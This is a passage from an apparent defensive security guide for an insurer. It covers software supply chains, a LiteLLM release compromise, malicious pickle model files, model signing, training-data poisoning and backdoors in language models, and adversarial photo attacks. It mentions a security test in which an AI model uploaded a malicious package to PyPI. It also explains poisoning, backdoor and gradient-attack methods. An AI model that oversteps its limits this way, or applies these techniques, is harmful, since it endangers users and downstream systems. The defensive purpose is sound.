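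The insurer also has to agree its expectations with the supplier and keep checking that the work meets them. Otherwise, the two may misunderstand each other, as Anthropic and Irregular did about internet access in test environments.

Control 5.21 covers information security in the supply chain for information and communication technology. The insurer can use it to ask which components a supplier's product contains and how the supplier checks its own suppliers.

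These controls give the insurer little power over the developer of an open-weight model. The licence is usually the only contract between them, so the insurer cannot audit the training or demand evidence. It can examine what the developer has published, test the model and decide whether to use it.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a product, usually with each component's version, supplier, licence, hash and dependencies. It makes the inventory in 8.28 searchable by software. When a security firm announces that version 1.107.0 of a package is malicious, the insurer can find every affected system in minutes, including those where it was installed as a dependency of another package.

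The two main formats now cover AI. CycloneDX added machine-learning models in version 1.5, with fields for a model's task, datasets and performance. SPDX 3.0 has separate profiles for AI and datasets, and can link a model to the data used to train and test it. An entry for the insurer's language model might contain the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | claims-summariser, version 7 |
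| Derived from | Open-weight model, with publisher, exact version and hash |
| Licence | Commercial use and fine-tuning allowed |
| Format | safetensors |
| Original training data | "Public web text", according to the developer; no list available |
| Fine-tuning data | letters-2026-08, with hash |
| Used in | Letter summaries; payment requests |

The entry on the original training data relies solely on what the developer says. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that CycloneDX and SPDX document a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. Even so, an entry of "no list available" is useful to a risk owner, who might otherwise assume that somebody had checked.

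### How attackers released a malicious LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program use many language models through one interface. On October 21, 2026, its developers' release system published a version containing malware. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake in May, when someone put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

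On October 10 an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found an access token belonging to the owner of the company's account on GitHub, which hosts its code. The agents needed a token to propose code changes, but nobody had limited this one to that task. The attacker could use it to reach every repository, and soon stole two engineers' tokens as well.

The attacker then tried to make the release system fetch its code from a malicious repository. They could not get the change approved, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions. Normally a release also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. The company had relaxed this rule that week to speed up bug fixes, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker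 could have used the owner's token to remove the approval rule anyway.

The release stayed on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages, for under two hours. The security company Wiz estimated that it was downloaded about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

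*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the malware ran through Python's start-up hooks, which run code whenever Python starts. Installing the package was therefore dangerous even if the insurer's own program never used it.

### Exact versions and a waiting period

LiteLLM had already suffered a similar attack in March. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) attributes it to Trivy, a security scanner in the company's build system. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that the build system always installed the newest version of Trivy without checking its hash, so it automatically installed a malicious release. The attackers then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were available for about 40 minutes. Anyone who installed "litellm" during that time without specifying a version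 could have received one of them. LiteLLM's official Docker image (a package containing the program and everything it needs) was safe because it specified exact versions of its dependencies.

The insurer should therefore pin every package, including security tools, which means recording each one's exact version and hash in a lock file and installing only what matches. Pinning does not help if the insurer updates the lock file while a malicious version is available and pins that version. In November attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework package, about half an hour apart according to *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026). OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (2026) warns that both came from the legitimate publisher, and that lock files would not have protected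 anyone whose tools had selected either version.

A waiting period closes much of this gap. If the insurer installs only releases that are at least a week old, it avoids both bad releases of LiteLLM, which others found within hours. The wait also delays security fixes by a week, which conflicts with the advice in 8.28 to update regularly. Urgent fixes therefore need an exception, in which a person compares the new code with the old.

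Using fewer packages also helps. In May, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones, including Mistral AI's official package. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of installing the package (LiteLLM, 2026). The insurer should also check package names. In one of the security tests that went wrong at Anthropic, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026) identifies the package as `mlflow-ui`, which a hurried data scientist could easily mistake for part of MLflow, a popular tool for tracking training runs.

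### Build provenance

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a framework for recording how software was built. Its provenance record lists the build system, the source code and other inputs, and the hash of the result. Build level 1 requires this record to exist. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and prevents the developer's build scripts from accessing the signing key, so they cannot forge the record.

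Google (2023) proposed applying SLSA to models by treating training as the build. The record would then list the training code and the hashes of the datasets and weights. The insurer could use it to check that a supplier trained on the agreed dataset.

Provenance records are useful only if buyers compare them with what they expect. In the October attack, the genuine release system fetched code from the wrong repository. Buyers who checked the record could have noticed the switch if it listed the source repository, but not if it listed only the release system.

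### How a model file can run code

Downloading a model sounds safer than installing a program, since weights are only numbers. However, many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, explain that a pickle file is a sequence of instructions for a small interpreter, which rebuilds the saved object as follows:

1. The loading program opens the file and starts the interpreter.
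2. An instruction names a Python function, and the interpreter imports it. In an honest file, the function might turn stored bytes into a table of weights.
3. Further instructions supply the function's arguments.
4. Another instruction calls the function, and the result becomes part of the model.

A malicious model file can name a function that runs operating-system commands. The commands run while the file is loading, with all the access of the person or program that opened it. The file may also contain valid weights, in which case the model works normally and an accuracy test will not detect the attack.

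Hugging Face, which runs the largest public model hub, released an alternative called safetensors in 2022. A safetensors file contains the weights and a short description of their names, types and dimensions. The loader copies numbers into memory and has no instruction for calling a function. This removes the danger in opening the file, though the weights may still contain a backdoor. Some models also need separate Python scripts from the repository, which safetensors does not make safe.

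Pickle remains common. In March 2025, 16,661 Hugging Face repositories had at least 1,000 downloads a month, and Kellas and colleagues found that about 44.9% of them contained a pickle model. Many of these also offered safetensors, but 29 of the 100 most downloaded models came only as pickle. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) still calls pickle the most popular format for pre-trained models, but it cites Kellas and colleagues for this rather than a newer measurement.

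### What scanners and restricted loaders catch

Researchers have repeatedly found malicious models on Hugging Face. Pradhan and colleagues cite one search that found 91 among about 760,000 models (roughly one in 8,400) and another that found 14 among 12,793 (roughly one in 900). The searches used different detection methods, so the true rate is uncertain. It is presumably lower for a firm that downloads only from well-known developers. Kellas and colleagues list credential theft and remote control of the victim's computer among the effects of these models.

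Hugging Face scans uploaded models and displays warnings. Most scanners look for functions on a list of dangerous ones, so they catch familiar attacks but miss dangerous functions that aren't on the list. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious test models that got past two leading scanners. Scanners also raise false alarms. One flagged a harmless language model with over a million downloads, and the researchers had to read the file's operations and the source code of its library to confirm it was safe.

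A restricted loader, by contrast, allows only listed functions. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, now uses one by default. It is safer than a scanner but rejects some harmless models. Of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, 219 contained a model the loader could not load. Some libraries switch it off to keep their models working, which leaves users with only the scanners. Pradhan and colleagues also report an attack that gets past both the loader and the leading scanners.

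Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which analyses a library's source code to determine which functions its models legitimately need and blocks all others. It loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models, stopped all 84 malicious ones, and added under 3% to loading time. An attacker could still try to misuse the permitted functions. The simplest policy for the insurer is to refuse pickle altogether, which also makes a scanner's mistakes matter less.

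### What a model signature proves

Someone who breaks into a hub account can replace a safetensors file with one that has different weights. Model signing addresses this risk. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of its signing tool. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool as working with models of any format or size. HiddenLayer, a security firm that helps lead the project, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue is adopting the standard.

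A model often consists of many files. The tool hashes them, lists the names and hashes in a manifest m, and signs it:

m = (name₁, h₁), …, (nameₖ, hₖ), where hᵢ = H(fileᵢ)
s = Sign(private key, m)

The developer publishes the signature s and the manifest with the model. The insurer then makes two checks on its downloaded copy:

Verify(public key, m, s) = true
H(fileᵢ) = hᵢ for every file i

The first check fails if someone has changed the manifest or signed it with another key. The second fails if any file differs from the signed one.

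The insurer also has to know whose key it is. The developer can publish a key or use Sigstore, a service that replaces long-lived keys with a login to an existing account. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for that account, and a public log records the signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that, to verify the signature, the user specifies the identity they expect and the provider that vouches for it. The user needs to specify these because anyone can sign a model, and an impostor's signature is valid for the impostor's own account.

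A valid signature proves that the bytes have not changed since whoever controlled the stated key or account signed them. It does not prove that the signer had permission, that the developer trained the model on clean data, or that the model behaves well.

A model can pass signature verification without being exactly what its creators intended, so Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) goes slightly too far in suggesting that verification rules this out. LiteLLM's release system signed a malicious version in October, just as it would have signed any other version. LiteLLM has since stopped using a stored signing key for its releases, so there is no longer one to steal, but an attacker who controls the release system could still get a genuine signature.

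SciPy's *From Model to Trust* (2025) extends the signing method to datasets. Suppose the insurer buys 50,000 graded photos of damaged cars. A signature shows that they are the photos the seller supplied, but not that the grades are right. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can poison the data by changing what is at those addresses after publication. The insurer should store and hash its own copy of the data.

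### An intake procedure for open-weight models

The insurer needs a single process for bringing outside models into the company. The steps below start with the checks that take the least effort, and the model is opened only on an isolated machine.

| Step | Decision | Sign that someone skipped it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the purpose, the data and tools the model will reach, and the licence | Stop if the licence forbids the use or no one will own the model | Nobody can say who is responsible for the model |
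| 2. Follow the link from the developer's own website to the hub and record the exact version | Reject copies uploaded by strangers and names that merely look right | The settings say "latest" instead of a version |
| 3. Download to an isolated machine with no passwords, customer data or route to the internal network | Stop if the machine can reach the claims database | Model files sit on a data scientist's laptop |
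| 4. Check the file format | Accept safetensors; refuse pickle unless security staff approve a conversion | The model registry contains a pickle file |
| 5. Look for Python scripts in the repository | Prefer a model that needs none; otherwise review them like any outside code | The loading script allows the model to run its own code |
| 6. Verify the signature against the developer's expected identity | Reject a failed signature; if there is none, compare hashes from a second official source and record the weaker evidence | The record says "signature valid" but names no signer |
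| 7. Scan all the files | A warning stops the intake until someone explains it; a clean result only permits the next step | The scan is dated after the model's first use |
| 8. Test the model's behaviour and look for backdoors | The risk owner accepts or refuses the remaining risk | The file contains only the developer's own test results |
| 9. Add the model to the bill of materials, sign it with the insurer's key and copy it to the registry | Systems load models only from the registry | The live service contacts the public hub when it starts |

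Steps 4 and 6 will cause the most arguments. If a model is available only as a pickle file, converting it to safetensors normally means loading it first, which runs any malicious code it contains. Security staff should do this on a disposable machine with no network connection, copy out only the new file and examine it elsewhere. An attacker who controls the machine could alter the weights during conversion, so the original developer's signature does not authenticate the new file. Choosing another model is usually easier. Refusing every unsigned model would be safer than comparing hashes, but it would exclude many reputable developers who do not yet sign their models.

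Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the developer's signature no longer matches them. The insurer therefore signs each fine-tuned version itself. It records the hash of the original model so that it can find all the affected versions if the developer later announces a problem.

For the loader test in the threat model, the security team can submit a harmless pickle file that writes a line to a log when loaded. The file should get no further than step 4, and the log should stay empty.

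## Checking training data for poisoning

The intake procedure covers the packages and models the insurer fetches from outside. Customers also send in about 4,000 photos a month, and each one that reaches the training folder changes the damage classifier slightly. The ISO controls have no guidance on this, so the insurer has to rely on the NIST profile and on research.

### How a poisoned photo changes the weights

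Suppose the training folder holds n honest photos and an attacker has added p more. The average loss that training minimises then becomes:

(1/(n + p)) · [ Σ loss(f(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ) + Σ loss(f(x̃ⱼ, θ), ỹⱼ) ]

The left-hand sum is over the clean photos and the right-hand sum is over the attacker's. The training script processes both the same way, so a poisoned photo changes the weights just as a clean one does.

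The number of photos an attacker needs depends on the aim. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) distinguishes poisoning that makes a model perform worse from poisoning that induces a specific behaviour. To make the classifier worse in general, an attacker might bribe an assessor to grade wrecks as scratches. Thousands of correctly graded photos of wrecks move the weights in the opposite direction, so the attacker needs a large share of the data. The damage also shows up in the monthly accuracy test, unless the same assessor graded the test photos.

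Legitimate training data does much less to counteract a backdoor. An attacker might add photos of scratched cars with a certain sticker to the training folder, labelled with the highest damage grade. Hardly any legitimate photos show that sticker, so the classifier can learn that the sticker means severe damage without doing worse on those photos or in the accuracy test.

Customers choose the photos but not the grades, so to poison the data they have to submit photos of badly damaged cars with the sticker and rely on the assessors to grade them correctly. This attack is weaker because the classifier can learn to predict the grade from the damage without using the sticker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) cites earlier work that overcame this problem by weakening the natural features of the poisoned images. Against the insurer, an attacker could submit dim or distant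 photos in which the damage is hard to see, and include a repair bill in the claim so that the assessors still give a high grade.

### Data that is hostile on arrival

Access rules and hash checks don't stop the photos of stickered cars, because a logged-in customer submitted them through the web form and their hashes will always match.

How useful a hash is depends on when somebody computes it, as *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows. The researchers examined ten datasets that list the web addresses of images, which users download themselves. Some of the domains had expired and were for sale. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images. The researchers bought several domains for each dataset, served no images from them, and counted more than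 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

Poisoning much less than 0.01% of the data can be enough. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as pornographic worked more than 90% of the time. The captions were left unchanged, so the attacker faced much the same limit as the insurer's customers.

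Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who downloads the images see different content at the same address. Checking each image against a hash recorded at collection stops the attack completely, but it also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore have discarded more than half of the surviving images.

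Hashes don't stop frontrunning, the other attack in the study. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles on a fixed schedule and copies the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can insert false text shortly before an article is copied. Moderators soon remove the text from the live page, but it stays in the snapshot, and a hash can only show whether the snapshot has changed since it was made. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents this way. They made no edits themselves, and they acknowledge that bans and rate limits would lower the figure.

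Waiting before using new data helps against frontrunning. If Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and applied moderators' corrections, it would remove about 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% if it held the snapshot for five minutes. The insurer can similarly keep photos out of the training folder until the claim has closed and the fraud team has had time to object.

The study found no evidence that anyone had used the domain attack, and maintainers of six of the datasets have since published hashes. Attackers can also use other methods. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) notes that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in a modern training corpus, and examines text that attackers place on web pages they don't own.

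### How many documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the percentage of training data the attacker controlled. This made large models seem fairly safe, because an attacker would have to control an enormous amount of text to reach even 0.1% of their training data.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights and trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which consisted of ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successful backdoor made the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

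The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this had little effect on the backdoor.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which matters more to the insurer because it fine-tunes its language model on customers' letters. Souly and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

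The figure of 250 may not be a general threshold. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one may need more examples. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. They didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

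*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) partly answers that last question. With one of two designs of poisoned document, a backdoor planted during pretraining survived later training on clean data in models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean model, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the attack. But the poison made up 0.1% of the data, more than 600 times the 0.00016% in the earlier study, so it is still unknown whether 250 documents could do the same.

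Companies now treat training-data poisoning as a supply-chain problem. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and saved models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can make poisoning worse, even though it reduces the poisoned share of the total.

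In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to classify handwritten digits. They poisoned the training data with 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When the researchers put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7, even though none of the poisoned images showed those digits. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised that share to 60.5%. Without the patch, the network classified at most 0.3% of the test images as 7. The patch almost always worked on 0 to 4, with or without the clean images, so in this case the clean data helped an existing backdoor spread to new digits.

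In one experiment, a language model learned a backdoor only when its training set mixed clean data with the poisoned data. A model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. A copy trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

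The suggested explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the task (continuing a list) with the trigger (the name). Training can link the behaviour to either, and it favours the task, which is the more prominent feature. Clean examples show the task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model:

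L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q · n꜀))

Here L is the share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger is present, nₚ is the number of poisoned examples and n꜀ the number of clean ones. The value q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c reflect how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples:

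no clean examples: L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 3%
100,000 closely matching clean examples: L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 76%

The researchers treat the formula as a simplified hypothesis. It doesn't explain why a large enough amount of poison sometimes works without any clean data. The language experiments used two small models and data the researchers built for the purpose, so the size of the effect in a commercial model is unknown.

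Even so, the insurer should stop testing suspicious new photos separately from the rest of the training data. If the team trains a trial model on only November's 4,112 new photos and finds nothing odd, that proves little, because the other 199,000 photos are the kind of closely matching clean data that can activate a backdoor. The team should train the trial model on the full mixture and compare it with a model trained without the new photos.

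### What a random review finds

A person who looks through the data could notice the sticker, but only if the photos come up in the review. If b of N documents are bad and a reviewer reads a random sample of m, the chance of seeing at least one bad document is approximately:

P = 1 − (1 − b/N)ᵐ

With 250 bad documents among 100 million and a sample of 10,000:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.0000025)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.5%

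At a minute per document, that review takes 167 hours and has a 1 in 40 chance of finding any poisoned documents. Raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of about 1.2 million documents, or 20,000 hours. Random human review is therefore close to useless as a defence for web-scale data.

The insurer is in a much better position because it only has to review each month's new photos. If 40 of the 4,112 are bad, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. However, the reviewer also has to recognise a bad photo when it appears. A single car with a sticker looks normal, and the sample would contain about three on average. Sorting the photos by grade and customer makes it easier to spot three unrelated cars with the same sticker.

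### The checks in the NIST profile

Practice PW.3 in the NIST profile is to confirm the integrity of data before use. In the high-priority task PW.3.1, Booth and colleagues tell developers to analyse training, testing, fine-tuning and alignment data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering, and to reduce the risks they find. The medium-priority task PW.3.2 is to track where data came from and document which data has no known origin.

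The profile names methods but doesn't explain what each is good for. The table applies the main ones to the insurer's photos.

| Method | Use at the insurer | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Link every photo to a claim, a customer and a date | Photos with no known source; too many from one customer | A genuine customer with bad intentions |
| Integrity check | Compare hashes with the dataset's list | Changes after collection | Poison already present when the job computed the hashes |
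| Anomaly detection | Flag photos that differ from others with the same grade | Crude poison, or a distinct cluster of it | Poison that looks typical |
| Filtering | Reject duplicates, impossible grades and known triggers | Many copies of one photo | A trigger nobody has thought of |
| Fact-checking | Compare the grade with the repair bill | False grades | Correct grades on photos with a trigger |
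| Human review | Inspect a random sample and everything flagged | Odd patterns that make sense only to a person | Rare items, and changes too faint to see |

Provenance is the most useful of these checks for the effort it takes. It rarely identifies poisoned data by itself, but the team needs it to limit each customer's share of the training data and to find the other photos from a bad source.

Anomaly detection can use a trained classifier's features, the list of numbers it converts each photo into before giving a grade. Poisoned photos may share an unusual feature because of the trigger. *BhashaGuard* (2026) describes a method called spectral signatures, which flags statistical outliers among these features as possible poison. The team removes the outliers and retrains the classifier. This works best when the poisoned photos form a clear group, which an attacker who knows about the check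 will try to prevent.

Such filters have performed poorly in recent tests on text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on poisoned fine-tuning data, and most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. The poison looked like ordinary question-and-answer pairs on the right subject and contained no harmful content for a judge to flag. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) likewise reports poison that can survive dataset-level defences. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that training data can pass screening and still make a small research model misaligned.

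Filters that compare many examples at once look more promising. *TraceGuard* (2026) searches captioned images for patterns that a group of examples shares, and sets how much to remove without being given the amount of poison. It suppressed diverse attacks in tests with 19 attack configurations. However, it also removes some data from collections with no poison, and attacks designed against it remain a problem. The insurer's photos have grades instead of captions, so the method would need adapting.

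### A defence with a guarantee

All these checks try to find the poison. A certified defence instead limits what a given amount of poison can do, whether or not anyone finds it. The best-known example comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. With 250 parts, it works like this:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training photo to one of 250 parts, using a number calculated from the photo itself. Adding or deleting a photo therefore can't move any other photo to a different part.
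2. The insurer trains a separate model on each part. The training must be deterministic, so that the same photos always give the same model.
3. All 250 models grade a new photo, and the grade with the most votes wins.

Each inserted or deleted photo affects one part, and so at most one vote. Suppose 180 models vote for grade 1, 60 vote for grade 4, and the other 10 are split. A changed vote can take one from grade 1 and give it to grade 4, which narrows the gap by two. After 59 changes the count is 121 to 119, and grade 1 still wins. After 60 it is 120 to 120, and the result depends on the rule for ties. In general:

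guaranteed changes = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of votes for the winner and the runner-up, t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. In the example, the guarantee covers 59 or 60 changes, depending on t. Replacing a photo counts as one deletion and one insertion, so 59 changes cover 29 replacements.

For each new photo, the guarantee is that an attacker who made up to 59 changes to the training data hasn't affected the grade. The grade may still be wrong for other reasons. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, assuming the trigger wouldn't work on models trained without poison. If the sticker also fools a classifier trained on clean data, the insurer's problem is adversarial inputs rather than poisoning.

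The method loses a lot of accuracy because each model is trained on so little data. Levine and Feizi tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photos of ten kinds of object. The total times below are their time per model multiplied by the number of models.

| Parts | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one model | Changes withstood | Total training time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
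| 50 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 9 | 75 minutes |
| 250 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 5 | 145 minutes |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | 23.2% | None | 300 minutes |

"Changes withstood" is the largest number of changes at which the vote is still correct and guaranteed for at least half of the test photos. With 1,000 parts, the vote is correct for less than half even without an attack. More parts allow a larger lead for the winner, but they also make every model less accurate, and on these photos the second effect was larger. The lead of 180 votes to 60 in the example is therefore much larger than the insurer could expect on a typical photo. Handwritten digits are easier to classify, and with 3,000 parts the vote withstood 509 changes with 93.4% accuracy.

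Levine and Feizi get far better results with a version that defends only against changed labels. With 1,000 parts, it withstood 392 false labels on CIFAR-10 at 89.0% accuracy, because every model could learn general features from all the photos. The insurer's customers control the photos but not the labels, so this version protects against a corrupt assessor but not against the sticker.

Dividing the data by customer would suit the insurer better. If all of a customer's photos go into the same part, even a customer who sends forty photos can affect only one model. The guarantee is then measured in customers instead of photos, although an attacker with ten accounts counts as ten customers.

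Later work has reduced this drawback somewhat. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by using each example to train several models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) shows that splitting the training data into a few parts can give stronger guarantees than splitting it into many, if the individual models are robust. This result applies only to false labels and very wide networks.

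Voting on a whole grade is simple, but the original method doesn't suit language models, which write one token at a time. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) adapts it by calculating how much poisoned data an attacker would need to make a model produce a particular harmful word or phrase. In tests, dividing the data and combining the models cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. The adapted method might eventually be useful for the model that requests payments, where the harmful output is easy to specify.

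### What the insurer should do first

The steps below start with those that give the most protection for the least work.

1. **Record the source of every photo and letter.** The claims database already has the customer and the date, so the preparation job only needs to copy them. Mark anything with no known source.
2. **Limit each customer's share.** With a cap of three training photos per customer, an attacker needs 14 accounts to plant 40 photos. Fraud checks may notice 14 linked accounts more easily than 40 stickers.
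3. **Wait before using new data.** Photos enter the training folder only after the claim has closed. The classifier will be slightly less up to date.
4. **Apply simple rules automatically.** Reject duplicates, near-duplicates and grades that disagree with the repair bill, and keep a list of what the rules rejected. A sudden rise in rejections from one source is a warning.
5. **Hash the screened dataset.** This keeps the result of the earlier steps from changing unnoticed.
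6. **Review 300 new photos a month, plus everything flagged.** At a minute each, the random sample takes five hours. The reviewer should see photos with the same grade side by side.
7. **Compare models trained with and without the new photos.** This costs an extra training run. It will probably miss an attacker who adds three photos a month, so the team should also occasionally leave out a whole year's data.
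8. **Add anomaly detection and measure it.** Planting marked photos in a copy of the data, as the threat model requires, shows how many the detector finds. If it finds very few, the team should drop it and spend the time on reviews.
9. **Consider voting among separate models.** At present the loss of accuracy would affect every honest customer, while the €5,000 limit already caps the harm from a false rating. The balance would change if the insurer removed that limit.

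For the language model, these steps cover only the letters used in fine-tuning. Any check for poisoning in the developer's original training has to use the finished weights.

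## Making models resist adversarial inputs

A customer can deliberately cause a classifier trained only on clean photos to make mistakes. For example, if the customer photographs a scratched bumper and changes most of the pixel values by amounts too small to see, the classifier may give the car the highest damage grade.

Input validation, the usual answer under controls 8.26 and 8.28, does not stop this. The web form could also check that every pixel value lies between 0 and 255, but an adversarial photo would pass because attackers keep its values in that range. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, describe an attack that pulls the altered image back into the valid range whenever a change would take it outside.

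A validator can check a claim number for quotation marks, which have a special function in database commands, but it can't check a photo this way because no pixel value has such a function. To reject the altered photo, the web form would have to reliably detect that it shows only a scratch, which would require a better damage classifier than the one it was protecting.

### How small changes add up

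During training, the insurer adjusts the weights θ to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the photo to make the loss large:

maximise over δ: loss(f(x + δ, θ), y), where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the original photo, y is its correct grade, δ is the list of changes (one for each pixel value) and ε is the largest change allowed. To get a particular grade, an attacker instead minimises the loss for that grade.

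A linear model shows why a small ε can be enough. Suppose a simple classifier adds up 10,000 features, such as the brightness of each pixel in a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀

A positive score means severe damage. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may shift each feature by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 5 on the scale from 0 to 255. The attacker raises the features with positive weights and lowers the others, so that every change pushes the score upwards:

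change in score = 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

A photo that scored −1 now scores +1, so the classifier reports severe damage. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.01 × 0.02 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth as much. A classifier can therefore classify grainy photos accurately and still fail on an altered photo that looks clean.

Many neural networks, though nonlinear, respond roughly linearly to small changes in their input. An attacker can therefore slightly change millions of pixel values in a photo, and the effects on the output add up.

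### How attackers find the changes

An attacker who has the weights can calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the photo, which shows how the loss responds to each pixel value. The attacker changes every value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, recalculates the gradient and repeats:

δ ← project(δ + α · sign(gradient))

Here α is the step size, and "project" means cutting back any change that exceeds ε. The technique is usually called projected gradient descent (PGD), although the attacker moves up the gradient to increase the loss. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten steps with α = 2 and ε = 8, on the scale from 0 to 255.

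Customers don't have the classifier's weights, but they can still attack it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025) describes two strategies that don't require the weights. In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the live system and adjusts them based on its outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares an input on a different model and hopes that it also fools the target. Transfer attacks often work, presumably because models that learn similar tasks rely on similar features.

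Some attacks also work through physical objects, like the printed spectacle frames. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign that caused a classifier to label it a speed limit sign. In the same year Anish Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier identified as a rifle from many angles. The pattern on such an object has to work despite changes in light, distance and camera position, so it is usually easy to see. The insurer's customers can edit the photo file instead. If the insurer accepted only live photos from its own app, they would need something like a printed pattern on the car door.

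### Training on attacked photos

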